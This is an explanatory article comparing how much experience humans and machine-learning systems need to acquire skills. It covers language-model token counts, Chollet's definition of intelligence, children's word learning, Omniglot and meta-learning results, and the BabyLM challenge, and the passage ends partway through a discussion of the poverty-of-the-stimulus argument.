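# Sample efficiency in human and machine learning

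## What sample efficiency means and how it is measured

Sample efficiency is how well a learner performs for a given amount of experience. The learner can be a person, an animal or a computer program, and the experience can be sentences heard, games played, hours of driving or worked examples. If two learners reach the same skill level, the one that needed less experience is more sample-efficient. Some authors call it data efficiency.

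People are far more sample-efficient than neural networks, at least on the usual counts. A new employee at an insurance office might learn how the firm files a claim by watching a colleague do three or four, trying a few herself, and asking about an odd case. By the end of her first week, she mostly works alone. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI trained its large language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in basic training alone, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). A person who takes in 2,000 words an hour, sixteen hours a day, would need about two million years to get through that much text.

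This comparison is unfair to the model because the clerk could already read, talk to colleagues and fill in a form when she arrived, and the count of three or four examples leaves out how she learned those skills. Most of the difficulty in measuring sample efficiency lies in deciding whether and how to count such earlier learning.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, which is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training is the process of setting these numbers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token.

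The first and largest stage is pretraining. A program called a tokenizer cuts a huge body of text into tokens, each worth roughly three quarters of an English word. The network runs through the text and, at every position, assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The loss measures how badly it does:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token that actually came next, and $p$ is the probability the network assigned to it. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, while a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. After each batch of text, an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Researchers then check the loss on held-out text, which the network has never trained on, to see whether the improvement carries over. The total calculation this takes is called the compute.

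Two further stages usually follow. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, a checker or grader scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. DeepSeek-AI used both stages to produce separate models specialized in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them all.

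Unlike training, in-context learning doesn't change the model's parameters. A user puts a few examples or instructions into the input, and the model applies them to what follows in that session.

A prior is whatever a learner brings to a task before it sees any of the task's data. A person's prior includes what she inherited through evolution and everything she has learned since birth. A neural network's prior includes the design its engineers chose and, after pretraining, everything that pretraining encoded in its parameters.

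### Counting a lifetime of words

The usual estimate of human language experience is simple multiplication. At 2,000 words an hour, for 16 waking hours a day, over 18 years:

$$2{,}000 \times 16 \times 365 \times 18 \approx 210 \text{ million words}$$

The figure is rough but probably not far off. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) uses about 350 million words for an average college-aged person, a number from Levy and colleagues (2012).

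On the machine side, models whose developers publish their token counts give a range. Near the bottom of it among this year's models, *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) gives about 10.5 trillion tokens for each of two models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion is near the top. Dividing by 210 million gives ratios of 50,000 and 157,000. (Strictly, this divides tokens by words. Converting the words to tokens first brings the ratios down by a quarter, to about 37,500 and 118,000.)

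Published ratios vary much more widely than that. At the high end, Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, puts the difference at "close to a million fold". The low end comes from a May 2026 conversation among the leaders of Google's Gemini project, published by The Transcript Desk as *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. In the transcript, the engineer Noam Shazeer says human learning is a thousand times as efficient as that of current language models. The speaker labels are unreliable (one joke about twins is attributed to two different people), so his colleague Jeff Dean may have said this instead. But the estimate is based on a figure of a billion words in a human lifetime, and Shazeer had already used that figure in February 2025, when he told Patel that a person has seen a billion tokens.

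| Estimate | Human experience | Model's training data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shazeer, in The Transcript Desk | 1 billion words, whole life | "trillions" of words | about 1,000 |
| 18-year count against *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* | 210 million words | 10.5 trillion tokens | about 50,000 |
| 18-year count against *DeepSeek-V4* | 210 million words | 33 trillion tokens | about 157,000 |
| Patel | 200 million tokens, to adulthood | tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens | "close to a million" |

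Shazeer's and Patel's estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, and nearly all of the gap comes from the word counts they used. Shazeer's human count was five times Patel's. A billion words at 2,000 an hour takes about 86 years, so Shazeer was counting a whole long life, while Patel stopped at adulthood. The remaining factor of two hundred comes from the amount of training data. Shazeer's ratio of one thousand needs a model trained on one trillion words, and Patel's ratio of one million needs one trained on 200 trillion. One trillion is too low for any of the models above. 200 trillion is six times DeepSeek-V4-Pro's count, and outsiders can't check whether the largest closed models reach it unless the developers publish their totals. For the models that anyone can check, "around a hundred thousand" is a better summary than either estimate.

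Even that figure depends on choices about what to count. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a family of Romanian models, points out that different tokenizers split the same document into very different numbers of tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) reports training on 12.5 trillion tokens by its own tokenizer, and calculates that the same text would be more than 15 trillion tokens under any of the others it compared. That difference changes a ratio by about a fifth, which hardly matters here.

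Repetition can matter more. One complete pass through a training set is an epoch, and a developer with little text may run many. Ten epochs over 100 million words could be counted as 100 million words of data or as a billion words of exposure. *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (2026) therefore lists the two separately for each model it tests. The 210 million for people is a count of exposure, so it includes words they reread or rehear.

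Comparing only language leaves out the rest of a child's input. A child hears "cup" while looking at a cup, whereas a model trained on text gets only the word. If raw bytes of vision are counted, the child's input can even exceed the model's. In figures from the Vietnamese news report *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh*, Yann LeCun estimates a four-year-old's visual input at about 100 terabytes, compared with about 60 terabytes of text for a model.

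People also disagree about when to start counting a person's training data. In the Gemini conversation, Koray Kavukcuoglu, another of the project's leaders, objected that evolution has already "pre-trained" people, and Shazeer answered that the source code is quite small. Patel makes the same reply with numbers. The human genome is about 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2 percent codes for proteins, while a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes, so the genome can't contain anything like a pretrained network. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings and goals for the learning process, and that the learning itself still happens after birth. The argument seems right that the genome's size limits how much knowledge a newborn can inherit. But that size doesn't limit how much a well-tuned way of learning can help, so the argument can't show that evolution's contribution was small.

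The hardest choice is the level of performance to match. Write $n(s)$ for the experience a learner needs to reach skill level $s$. The ratio that people want is

$$R(s) = \frac{n_{\text{model}}(s)}{n_{\text{human}}(s)}$$

and it can take a different value for every skill and every level. The published ratios are something cruder, total data over total data. Thirty-three trillion tokens is what DeepSeek-AI chose to spend on one model that has to cover law, medicine, programming and a good deal else that no single adult knows. Nobody claims that fluent English takes that many. A developer also has little reason to stop at the minimum, since one training run serves every later user. For skills that the model shares with an 18-year-old, then, its total training data is an upper bound on $n_{\text{model}}(s)$, possibly a very loose one. For anything the 18-year-old can do and the model still can't,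 the total is a lower bound.

### Skill relative to what the learner started with

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills over a range of tasks, relative to the knowledge it starts with, its experience and how hard the tasks are to generalize to. This accounts for any head start. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice on tasks that nobody told them about in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent.

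He objected to tests that measure only skill. A developer can give a system skill at a known task by building in the knowledge, as the programmer of a chess engine might, or by supplying unlimited practice. Skill gained in either way is weak evidence of how the system would cope with a task its developer had not foreseen.

A raw count of examples already deals with practice. Chollet adds two corrections. One is for difficulty. Let $H(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$, and $H(x \mid y)$ the length of the shortest program that does so when handed $y$. Let $S$ be the shortest program that does well enough on the test, and $S_{\text{train}}$ the shortest that performs optimally on the practice material. The generalization difficulty of the task is then

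$$GD = \frac{H(S \mid S_{\text{train}})}{H(S)}$$

which lies between 0 and 1. When whatever worked in practice also works on the test, $GD$ is zero, and success shows no ability to generalize. A value near 1 means that the practice solution is almost no help. Ten examples that lead to a zero-difficulty test and ten that lead to a hard one are the same number of samples and very different achievements. (No algorithm can compute $H$ in general, so the formula works as a guide to designing tests more than as something to plug numbers into.)

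The other correction is for priors, though Chollet applies it only to some of them. He argues that a comparison is fair only if both learners have the same knowledge priors, such as the expectation that objects persist when out of sight. He doesn't correct for meta-learning priors, which govern how a learner turns experience into skill, because he considers them the intelligence that the test is meant to measure. (In machine learning, meta-learning usually means training a system on many small learning problems so that it picks up new ones faster.) He concedes that the line between the two kinds of prior is blurry.

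Chollet's accounting helps with the argument about evolution. If Patel is right that evolution mostly supplied a good way of learning, the machine should get no allowance for it, because having a better way of learning is what it means to be more intelligent. If evolution supplied a lot of ready-made knowledge, the machine should get a matching head start. The disagreement therefore depends on what the genome contains, and the genome's size answers only part of that question.

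Chollet says that other definitions may be just as valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, supports the definition but questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to it. A comparison of sample efficiency needs the corrections however one defines intelligence.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

People often say that language models need a hundred thousand times more data than humans, and also that they can learn a new task from a handful of examples. Both claims can be true because they refer to different quantities.

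The ratios in the table concern the data needed to train a model *from scratch*, starting with parameters that hold no knowledge, and the human counterpart of this training is growing up.

The *extra data to add one skill* to a system that has already been through pretraining is a separate quantity, and the closest counterpart to the clerk's week. Totals for whole models give a sense of scale. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that SmolLM3, a small open model, was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens in pretraining and the stages just after it, and then on 37.5 billion in the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. For Olmo 3, another open family, the figures are about 6.1 trillion and 45 billion. In both cases the later data came to less than one percent of the earlier data, but it was still well over a hundred times what a person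 hears and reads by 18. It had to cover every behaviour the developers wanted, and the totals don't show how much data any single behaviour needed.

Patel thinks machines compare worst with humans when learning new skills after pretraining. Even if pretraining is only catching up with evolution, he argues, that can't explain why a pretrained model still needs hundreds of experts to write examples and grading criteria for each new skill. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. He adds that a student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while reinforcement learning can have a model attempt the same problem hundreds or thousands of times. The argument is good, but the evidence for it is thin. It relies on job advertisements from companies that sell training data, which show how specialized the data has become but not how little would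 have been enough.

The third quantity is the number of *examples needed within one session*, through in-context learning. This number can be very small, and a session can hold many examples. DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepts up to a million tokens of input, about as many words as a person takes in over three weeks. But in-context learning doesn't change the model's parameters, so the next session starts without the material unless someone saves it and supplies it again. Continual learning means continuing to learn during use and keeping what was learned without losing earlier abilities. The clerk does this without trying. She learned to file a claim from three or four examples, few enough to fit in a session, and she still knows how the following month.

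The tasks in the following sections measure different quantities. A child learning a first language and a network training on a fixed amount of text are both learning from scratch. Learning to drive or handle objects is mostly about adding a skill. A teenager already has years of experience moving around the world, and a machine may or may not have had some equivalent. Learning a new word or solving a puzzle with unfamiliar rules comes closest to learning within a session. A job also requires learning within a session, and the learning has to last.

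## Learning a word or a written character from one example

Young children often get some idea of what a new word means after hearing it once, in passing. Psychologists call this fast mapping, and it is a popular example of how little data people need, although the experiment that made it famous found less than is commonly assumed.

### One mention of "chromium"

Carey and Bartlett (1978), in *Acquiring a Single New Word*, tested 19 three-year-olds at nursery school. During an everyday activity such as setting up for snacks, a teacher asked each child to fetch one of two trays, the chromium one and not the red one. The chromium tray was olive green. Nobody told the children to learn anything, and a child could get the right tray just by avoiding the red one. Seven to ten days later, an experimenter laid out nine colours and asked for the chromium one.

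Eight of the 19 picked olive, but so did 30% of a control group who had never heard the word, perhaps because olive looked like the odd one out. The difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant. Other tests gave better evidence of learning. Eight children could reliably say which words were colour words, and four of them accepted "chromium" as one while rejecting the nonsense word "tearval". One child called olive "crum". Ten weeks later the teachers used the word twice more, and even after that only one child had fully learned that it meant olive. Eight had learned nothing. The rest had picked up fragments, for example that olive had a name of its own, or (wrongly) that "chromium" was another word for green.

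Carey and Bartlett therefore described a fast mapping phase that captures a small part of a word's meaning and a long, slow phase that fills in the rest. Later accounts often mention only the fast phase. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, write that about half of the children remembered which colour the word went with about five weeks later. In the 1978 report, however, half of the children had picked up at least something after about a week.

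Research on how long learners remember such words has given mixed results. Spiegel and Halberda (2011), in *Rapid fast mapping abilities in 2 year olds*, cite a 1997 experiment by Markson and Bloom in which children still remembered a single new word after a month. Vlach and Sandhofer (2012), in *Fast Mapping Across Time*, tested 216 children and 54 adults at delays of up to a month and found that they forgot new words rapidly. How learners work out a word's meaning may also affect whether they remember it. Children tend to assume that a new word refers to something they can't already name, which psychologists call mutual exclusivity. According to *Mutual Exclusivity Promotes Children’s Initial Mapping, but Not Long-Term Memory, for Words* (2021), this strategy helps a child choose the right object but doesn't help the child remember the word. Choosing the right object straight after hearing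 a word is therefore weak evidence that a child has learned it.

Fast mapping also depends on what the child already knows. A single mention can teach a child something about a new colour word, but only after the child has learned the first colour words, which takes a lot of work. Carey and Bartlett cite a dissertation by Rice, who taught colour words to 11 children who knew none and were about the same age as the children in the "chromium" study. They needed 85 trials on average to learn to say "red" and 52 to learn "green". Telling the two apart took seven of them a further 430 trials on average, and the other four still couldn't do it after 1,000. In the "chromium" study, though, children with large colour vocabularies learned the new word no better than children with small ones.

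### Weighing up possible meanings

Suppose someone points at a Dalmatian and says "fep". The word could mean Dalmatians, dogs, animals, spotted things or the front half of a dog. Xu and Tenenbaum treat the learner's problem as one of probability. Each candidate meaning $h$ has a prior probability $p(h)$, which is how plausible it was before any examples $X$ came along. Bayes' rule then gives its probability afterwards:

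$$p(h \mid X) = \frac{p(X \mid h)\,p(h)}{\sum_{h'} p(X \mid h')\,p(h')}$$

They assume that the examples are random draws from the things the word covers. If a meaning covers all $n$ examples, then

$$p(X \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{\text{size}(h)}\right)^n$$

and if it misses any of them, the value is zero. They call this the size principle. It favours narrow meanings, and favours them more strongly with each consistent example.

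Suppose, with invented numbers, that the only candidate meanings are "Dalmatian", "dog" and "animal", covering 10, 100 and 1,000 objects. The learner starts out fairly sure that new words name ordinary kinds like dogs. After one Dalmatian, the products of prior and likelihood are 0.1/10 = 0.01, 0.8/100 = 0.008 and 0.1/1,000 = 0.0001. Dividing each product by their sum gives the fourth column below. For three Dalmatians, each prior is divided by the cube of the size instead.

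| Meaning of "fep" | Objects covered | Prior | After one Dalmatian | After three Dalmatians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatian | 10 | 0.1 | 55.2% | 99.2% |
| dog | 100 | 0.8 | 44.2% | 0.8% |
| animal | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.6% | 0.0001% |

The second and third Dalmatians don't rule out any meanings, since they are also dogs and animals. But if "fep" meant dog, three random feps would all be Dalmatians only one time in a thousand. To decide whether a Labrador is a fep, the learner adds up the probabilities of the meanings that include Labradors. The total is 45% after one example and 0.8% after three.

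People extend a new word less broadly after three closely matching examples than after one. Xu and Tenenbaum showed 22 students pictures of one or three things with a made-up name and asked them to find others with that name. After one example, the students extended the word to the wider everyday kind (from a Dalmatian to other dogs, for instance) 76% of the time. After three closely matching examples, they did so 16% of the time. For 3- and 4-year-olds, who were asked about toys one at a time, the figures were 40% and 6%. The experimenter had named the single toy three times, so both groups of children heard the word equally often. The difference therefore counts against the idea that children only tally how often a word and a kind of object occur together.

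The model's generalizations depend heavily on its prior. A learner who gave every possible set of objects the same prior would always prefer the set containing just the examples, and so would never extend a word to anything new. Xu and Tenenbaum got their model's candidate meanings by asking adults how similar the objects were and grouping the objects accordingly. So the model shows how a learner with human-like categories could use a few examples well, but it doesn't explain where the categories come from.

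### Characters as small programs

In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum applied Bayesian learning to handwriting, where the possible hypotheses can't be listed manually. They collected Omniglot, a dataset of 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems that records the pen strokes as well as the finished images. In the main test, a person or program sees one image of an unfamiliar character and has to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet in someone else's handwriting, so random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time.

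Their model, Bayesian Program Learning, represents each character as a short program for drawing it. It first studies characters from 30 alphabets that don't appear in the test, learning which pen movements are common and how much people's drawings vary. It can then compose a new character as follows:

1. Choose how many strokes the character has, and how many smaller movements make up each stroke, in line with how often each number occurs in the background alphabets.
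2. Fill each stroke with movements from a learned library, where each choice depends on the movement before it.
3. Give each movement a definite size and curve.
4. Decide where each stroke begins: at the start of an earlier stroke, at its end, somewhere along it, or independently.

This yields a character *type*, such as "the letter A". To produce one particular drawing of it, the model adds small wobbles to the strokes, shifts their starting points, stretches or tilts the whole thing, and converts the pen's path into inked pixels. If $\psi$ is the type, $\theta^{(m)}$ the strokes of the $m$-th drawing and $I^{(m)}$ its image, the probability of the whole process is

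$$P(\psi)\prod_{m=1}^{M} P(\theta^{(m)} \mid \psi)\,P(I^{(m)} \mid \theta^{(m)})$$

To recognize a character, the model runs this process in reverse. Given one image, it quickly searches for programs that someone could have followed to draw it, refines the most promising, and keeps the best few. It then tries to redraw each of the 20 test images with those programs, allowing for normal variation in handwriting, and chooses the image they fit best.

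The program-learning model had an error rate of 3.3%, compared with 4.5% for people. People answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy, so they could probably have done better. A standard convolutional network, a type of neural network designed for images, had an error rate of 13.5%, and one that another group had built for this kind of task had 8.0%. The program-learning model's error rate rose to 14.0% when Lake and colleagues restricted it to a single stroke per character, and to 11.0% when they instead removed what it had learned about how drawings of the same character vary.

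People and the model were also each shown one new character and asked to draw new examples of it, and judges tried to tell which set the machine had drawn. The judges were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and only 3 of the 48 did reliably better than chance. When people and the model instead invented a new character in the style of an unfamiliar alphabet, judges were right 49% of the time.

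These results are impressive, but the comparison with the networks was uneven. The model was trained on recorded pen strokes while the networks were trained only on images, and the model's designers had already built in the fact that people write characters with a pen.

### Practising on many small problems

Neural networks soon did better with meta-learning. Researchers trained a network on thousands of one-example problems, called episodes, each with different characters, instead of training it to recognize one fixed set. A prototypical network, for instance, learns to convert images into lists of numbers so that two drawings of the same character are close together. It then classifies a new image by finding the nearest example.

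By 2018, several such networks had error rates between 2.6% and 6.2%, which looks like human performance. But *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) pointed out that most researchers had made the test easier. Their networks had to distinguish characters from different alphabets, which is easier than distinguishing characters within one alphabet, and had trained on more characters, including rotated copies. When Lake and colleagues retrained a prototypical network on the original task, its error rate rose from 4.0% to 13.7%. The table gives error rates for the original kind of test, by how much background material each system was trained on.

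| System | 5 alphabets | 30 alphabets | 30 alphabets plus rotated copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Program Learning | 4.3% and 4.0% | 3.3% | – |
| Standard convolutional network | 24.0% and 22.3% | 13.5% | – |
| Prototypical network | 30.8% and 29.3% | 13.7% | 6.0% |
| Attentive recurrent comparator | – | – | 1.5% |

(The paired figures come from two different sets of five alphabets. The attentive recurrent comparator, a network that looks back and forth between two images, also trained on distorted copies.)

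Training on five alphabets is the most human-like condition, since most people know only one or a few. In that condition, the prototypical network made about seven times as many errors as the program-learning model. But with enough extra training material, one network made fewer errors than people, whose error rate was 4.5%. Networks lagged further behind at drawing. They produced some convincing new examples of a character, but others varied too much or too little. No new system had attempted all five Omniglot tasks.

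Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used meta-learning on a different one-example problem, understanding a new word in combination with familiar ones. Someone who learns what "skip" means can immediately understand "skip backwards", but critics had argued since the 1980s that neural networks can't combine words in this systematic way.

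Lake and Baroni invented a small language whose words stand for coloured circles or for operations on them. "Dax" means red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. "Fep" triples the circle before it, so "dax fep" is red red red. "Blicket" alternates its neighbours, so "wif blicket dax" is green red green. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is blue green red green. Twenty-five people studied 14 examples, which stayed on the screen, and then worked out 10 new instructions, getting 80.7% right.

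The network was a transformer, the design used in most language models, with only 1.4 million parameters. It trained on 100,000 episodes, each with a new randomly generated set of rules, 14 study examples and 10 questions. Lake and Baroni then froze its parameters and tested it on the rules people had faced, which they had kept out of training. It scored 82.4% when they sampled its answers according to their probabilities, and 100% in the best run when they took its most probable answers.

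Lake and Baroni's training method encouraged the close match between 80.7% and 82.4%. They wanted a model of human behaviour, including mistakes, so during training they replaced some correct answers with typical human errors, at about the rate people made them. The 100% is therefore better evidence that the network had learned to infer rules from a few examples.

The same method worked on the existing SCAN test, in which a network sees the command "jump" once by itself and must then follow instructions such as "jump around right twice". The error rate fell from 99.27% with ordinary training to 0.22%. But the network got everything wrong on sequences longer than any in training, and on three kinds of new sentence structure in another test.

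### New words for language models

In *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained on about as much language as a child hears could learn how to learn new words. They collected groups of five sentences that shared an uncommon word, replaced that word with a placeholder, and trained a small language model to predict each group of sentences. Every group used the same placeholder, so the model could infer its meaning only from the other sentences in the group. The rest of the training data was ordinary text.

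One set of models trained on 5.8 million tokens of speech to children, and another on 7.8 million tokens from a wider mix of sources. Either amount is within what a child hears in a year. Each model was tested by giving it four sentences for each of four unfamiliar words and having it pick which word belonged in another sentence. The two sets scored 72% and 77% respectively, compared with 25% for guessing. On the same tests, Llama-3 8B, a fairly small 2024 model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, scored 71% and 78% after pretraining on orders of magnitude more text.

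The comparison probably favours the small models somewhat. Their test sentences came from the same collections of text as their training sentences, and they had been trained on this exact format, which Llama-3 had not. No people took the test, so we don't know whether 77% is a human level. Still, the result is good evidence that a network can learn a useful prior about how words work from a child-sized amount of text. Wang and colleagues also report that fine-tuning Llama-3 improved its word learning even though they changed only the numbers representing two special tokens, so the model must already have had most of the ability.

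Humans and machines have been harder to compare on learning names for things they can see. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) reports on networks trained on recordings of children's everyday lives to match words with parts of images. The best networks grouped words sensibly by meaning, but their learning curves differed substantially from children's. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) reports a similar difference between children and language models.

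### Does the structure have to be built in?

This work suggests that one example is enough only for a learner with a good prior. Researchers disagree about how the learner gets that prior. Lake and colleagues argued in 2019 that a learner with little background experience needs strong assumptions about parts and causes, which they called "controversial but so far necessary". Tenenbaum still thinks machines should start with basic models of the world. In a November 2025 article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, he says that today's AI can start "very dumb", whereas people are intelligent from the start.

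A network can learn a suitable prior by practising on many related tasks. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes a formal link between this kind of training and Bayesian inference, in which a network trained on enough tasks from one family behaves as if it had a prior over that family. Researchers don't have to list a word's candidate meanings or program in a character's strokes. Lake and Baroni's network, for example, combined words systematically without built-in symbols or rules.

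A weaker version of the reply is that a network with good general-purpose visual features needs only a small adjustment to learn a new category. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* describes an experiment on this idea in which people learned new objects faster than the strongest convolutional networks when both had fewer than ten examples. Those networks used simple learning rules and hadn't been trained on episodes, so the result isn't evidence against meta-learning.

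The Omniglot figures are the best evidence for built-in structure, because the program-learning model needed only five alphabets for training. But its designers had supplied much of what the networks had to learn, which Chollet would count as a head start in knowledge. The model also works only on handwriting. The people in the experiment also had a head start from years of reading and writing.

Human priors also seem to be partly learned. The children in Rice's study needed hundreds of trials to learn their first colour words. Adults were much more likely than preschoolers to extend a new word from one Dalmatian to all dogs, and Xu and Tenenbaum suggest this may be a habit from long experience with words. So the evidence supports the claim that structured knowledge explains one-example learning, but not the further claim that someone has to build the structure in.

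It is still unclear how much practice a network needs and how widely the resulting prior applies. Lake and Baroni's network was trained on about 2.4 million study examples and questions, all from one family of artificial languages, while their participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the experiment but had a lifetime of experience with ordinary language. Wang and colleagues used only as much text as a child might encounter, but they trained for a single skill. Lake and Baroni conclude that meta-learning alone won't prepare a standard network for problems unlike the ones it practised on. Pretraining on very varied text is one way to widen the range. Llama-3 8B did about as well on new words as the specialized models without any special practice, though it was trained on far more data.

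## A child's first language

A three-year-old can pick up part of a word's meaning from one mention, but she has already heard millions of words by then. Learning a first language is the easiest task on which to compare people and machines, because researchers can train a language model on about as many words as a child hears, and even on transcripts of conversations in a child's home.

### How large the gap is

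The Stanford psychologist Michael Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, put rough bounds on human language experience. At the upper bound, a child hears about a million words a month, or 60 million by age five, and someone who also reads two or three books a week might reach 400 million by age 20. At the lower bound, a child hears about 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by age five. The models of the time had trained on 500 billion to a few trillion tokens, from about 1,000 times as much language as the best-read adults had experienced to about 100,000 times as much as the children who hear least. One of those models, Chinchilla, had trained on a trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion, which makes the gap 33 times wider than it was for Chinchilla.

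The low figure is harder to explain, because children who hear that little still learn to talk and, as Frank points out, can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

Later estimates fall in the same range. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank gives 30 to 40 million words as a rough upper bound by age three. His average rate of 561,000 words a month comes to about 20 million by that age. For age 12, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, give 24 to 84 million, based on recordings in which children heard 2 to 7 million words a year. The earlier count of 210 million words by age 18 is nearly 12 million a year. That has to cover reading too but is still high, and a lower count would make the ratio of machine to human data larger.

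In a 2023 article, Frank offered three explanations for the gap, all of which could be true. Children have a head start from evolution, they experience sights and other sensations along with words, and much of the language they hear comes from conversations they take part in, often with adults who simplify their speech. He added that part of the gap may come from unequal testing, because models tend to face complex reasoning problems while children get simple tasks and plenty of help. But he expected a gap to remain under fairer tests, since human adults pass most of the tests given to models despite having experienced far less language.

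### The BabyLM Challenge

BabyLM is a yearly competition, first held in 2023, to train the best language model on about as many words as a child hears. The main track allows 100 million words, the estimated number a child hears by age 12, rounded up. A smaller track allows 10 million, about what a child hears in the first two to five years.

The text only roughly resembles what a child hears. In the 2023 collection, transcripts of people talking to children made up 5% of the words, film subtitles 31%, and Wikipedia and its simplified English edition a quarter. The organizers wanted more speech to children but had access to fewer than 10 million words of it. By 2025 they had raised the share of such speech to 29% of the 100 million words.

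Many of the tests use minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets the pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so it doesn't have to follow any instructions. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the other tests in this year's round. Some check whether a model has basic knowledge of the world, or can keep track of which objects are in which box. Others fine-tune the model on tasks like judging whether one sentence follows from another. A third group compares models with people, for example by checking whether people read more slowly at words that the model gives a low probability.

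In the first round, the winning models trained on 100 million words. They scored higher on these tests of grammar and sentence understanding than Llama 2, a Meta model trained on at least ten thousand times as many. A model's total training data can therefore far exceed what it needs for a particular skill. However, the tests suited small models, and Llama 2 can do many things that they don't measure.

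One of those things is in-context learning. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that the organizers tried replacing the fine-tuning tasks with plain prompts that year, but models trained on this little data couldn't reliably learn from the prompt. They cite earlier work in which the internal mechanisms for in-context learning developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Wang and colleagues' small models did learn new words from context, but they had been trained on that exact task.

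### What the winning entries changed

The strongest entries have mostly changed the network's design or what it predicts. A masked model fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, instead of predicting the next token. The overall winner in 2023 was a masked model based on LTG-BERT, a design that combined several recent improvements to the transformer. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, trained on both kinds of prediction at once. The 2025 winners included a diffusion model, which learns to restore text with varying amounts missing, and a network that uses only some of its parts for each token. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the best 10-million-word entry on the language-task ranking that year was a masked model that adjusted which words it hid as training went on.

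One plausible reason that masking helps is that it creates more prediction tasks from each sentence. When a text is repeated in training, masking creates new tasks whenever the hidden words change, while next-word prediction repeats the same ones.

Models also improved by rereading the same text. The 2023 rules limited the number of words in the collection but not how often a model could go through them. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reported a strong correlation between the amount of computation used in training and the final score, even with so little data. In 2025 the organizers responded by capping total exposure at 100 million words in the small track and a billion in the others, or about ten passes through the data. They thought that dozens or hundreds of repetitions were unrealistic for a child and favoured teams with more computers. Some of the early progress therefore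 came from extra computation, which a later section discusses.

The most popular idea has been curriculum learning, in which a model trains on simple text before harder text. It was largely unsuccessful in 2023, when one team tried a variety of orderings and found few improvements over random order. It was again the most common approach in 2025, but still not among the most effective.

Children seem to start with simple language, so starting a network's training with it sounds natural. But Frank notes in his 2026 article that parents don't usually adjust their speech closely to a child's level, so children may not get much of a curriculum. A network may also not need to start with what is simple for a child. Short sentences might help a child who can't yet follow long ones, but a network can process a long sentence from the start, even if it predicts it badly.

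The fourth BabyLM round, in 2026, adds a multilingual track in English, Dutch and Chinese, and merges the earlier tracks for images and for interaction with a teacher model into the main ones, according to BabyLM's page. Its results are provisional because they have so far come from entrants' papers. Edman and Fraser (2026) report in *Qwenfant* that their model ranked first in the multilingual track when they submitted it, 11 points above their baseline. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) gives 80.75% as the best score posted in that track at the time of writing on BLiMP, the standard set of English minimal pairs.

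Qwenfant's gain is weaker evidence of sample efficiency than its rank suggests. Edman and Fraser had a large language model summarize the English training text and translate it into the other two languages. The small model stayed within its data limit, but the model that prepared its text had been trained on far more language than any child encounters. The gain suggests that concise, well-prepared text is more useful per word. It gives less support to the idea that machines can learn well from what children hear.

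### Grammar that children rarely hear

Overall scores can hide the cases that linguists care about most. In English, "The girl can swim" becomes "Can the girl swim?", and a child could conclude that you form a question by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front. That rule fails for "The girl who can swim is laughing", where the correct question is "Is the girl who can swim laughing?" Children rarely hear sentences that would show the rule is wrong, yet they learn the right one. Proponents of the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which goes back to Noam Chomsky in the 1960s, conclude that children must be born with constraints specific to language.

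Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, tested this on four parts of English grammar:

- **Yes/no questions**, as in the example above.
- **Reflexives.** In "Tom said Anna blamed herself", the last word can't be "himself", even though Tom is in the sentence.
- **Islands**, which are phrases that a question word can't come out of. "Who did she call after lunch?" is fine, but "Who did she call Sam after meeting?" isn't.
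- **"Wanna".** "Who do you want to win?" can't become "Who do you wanna win?"

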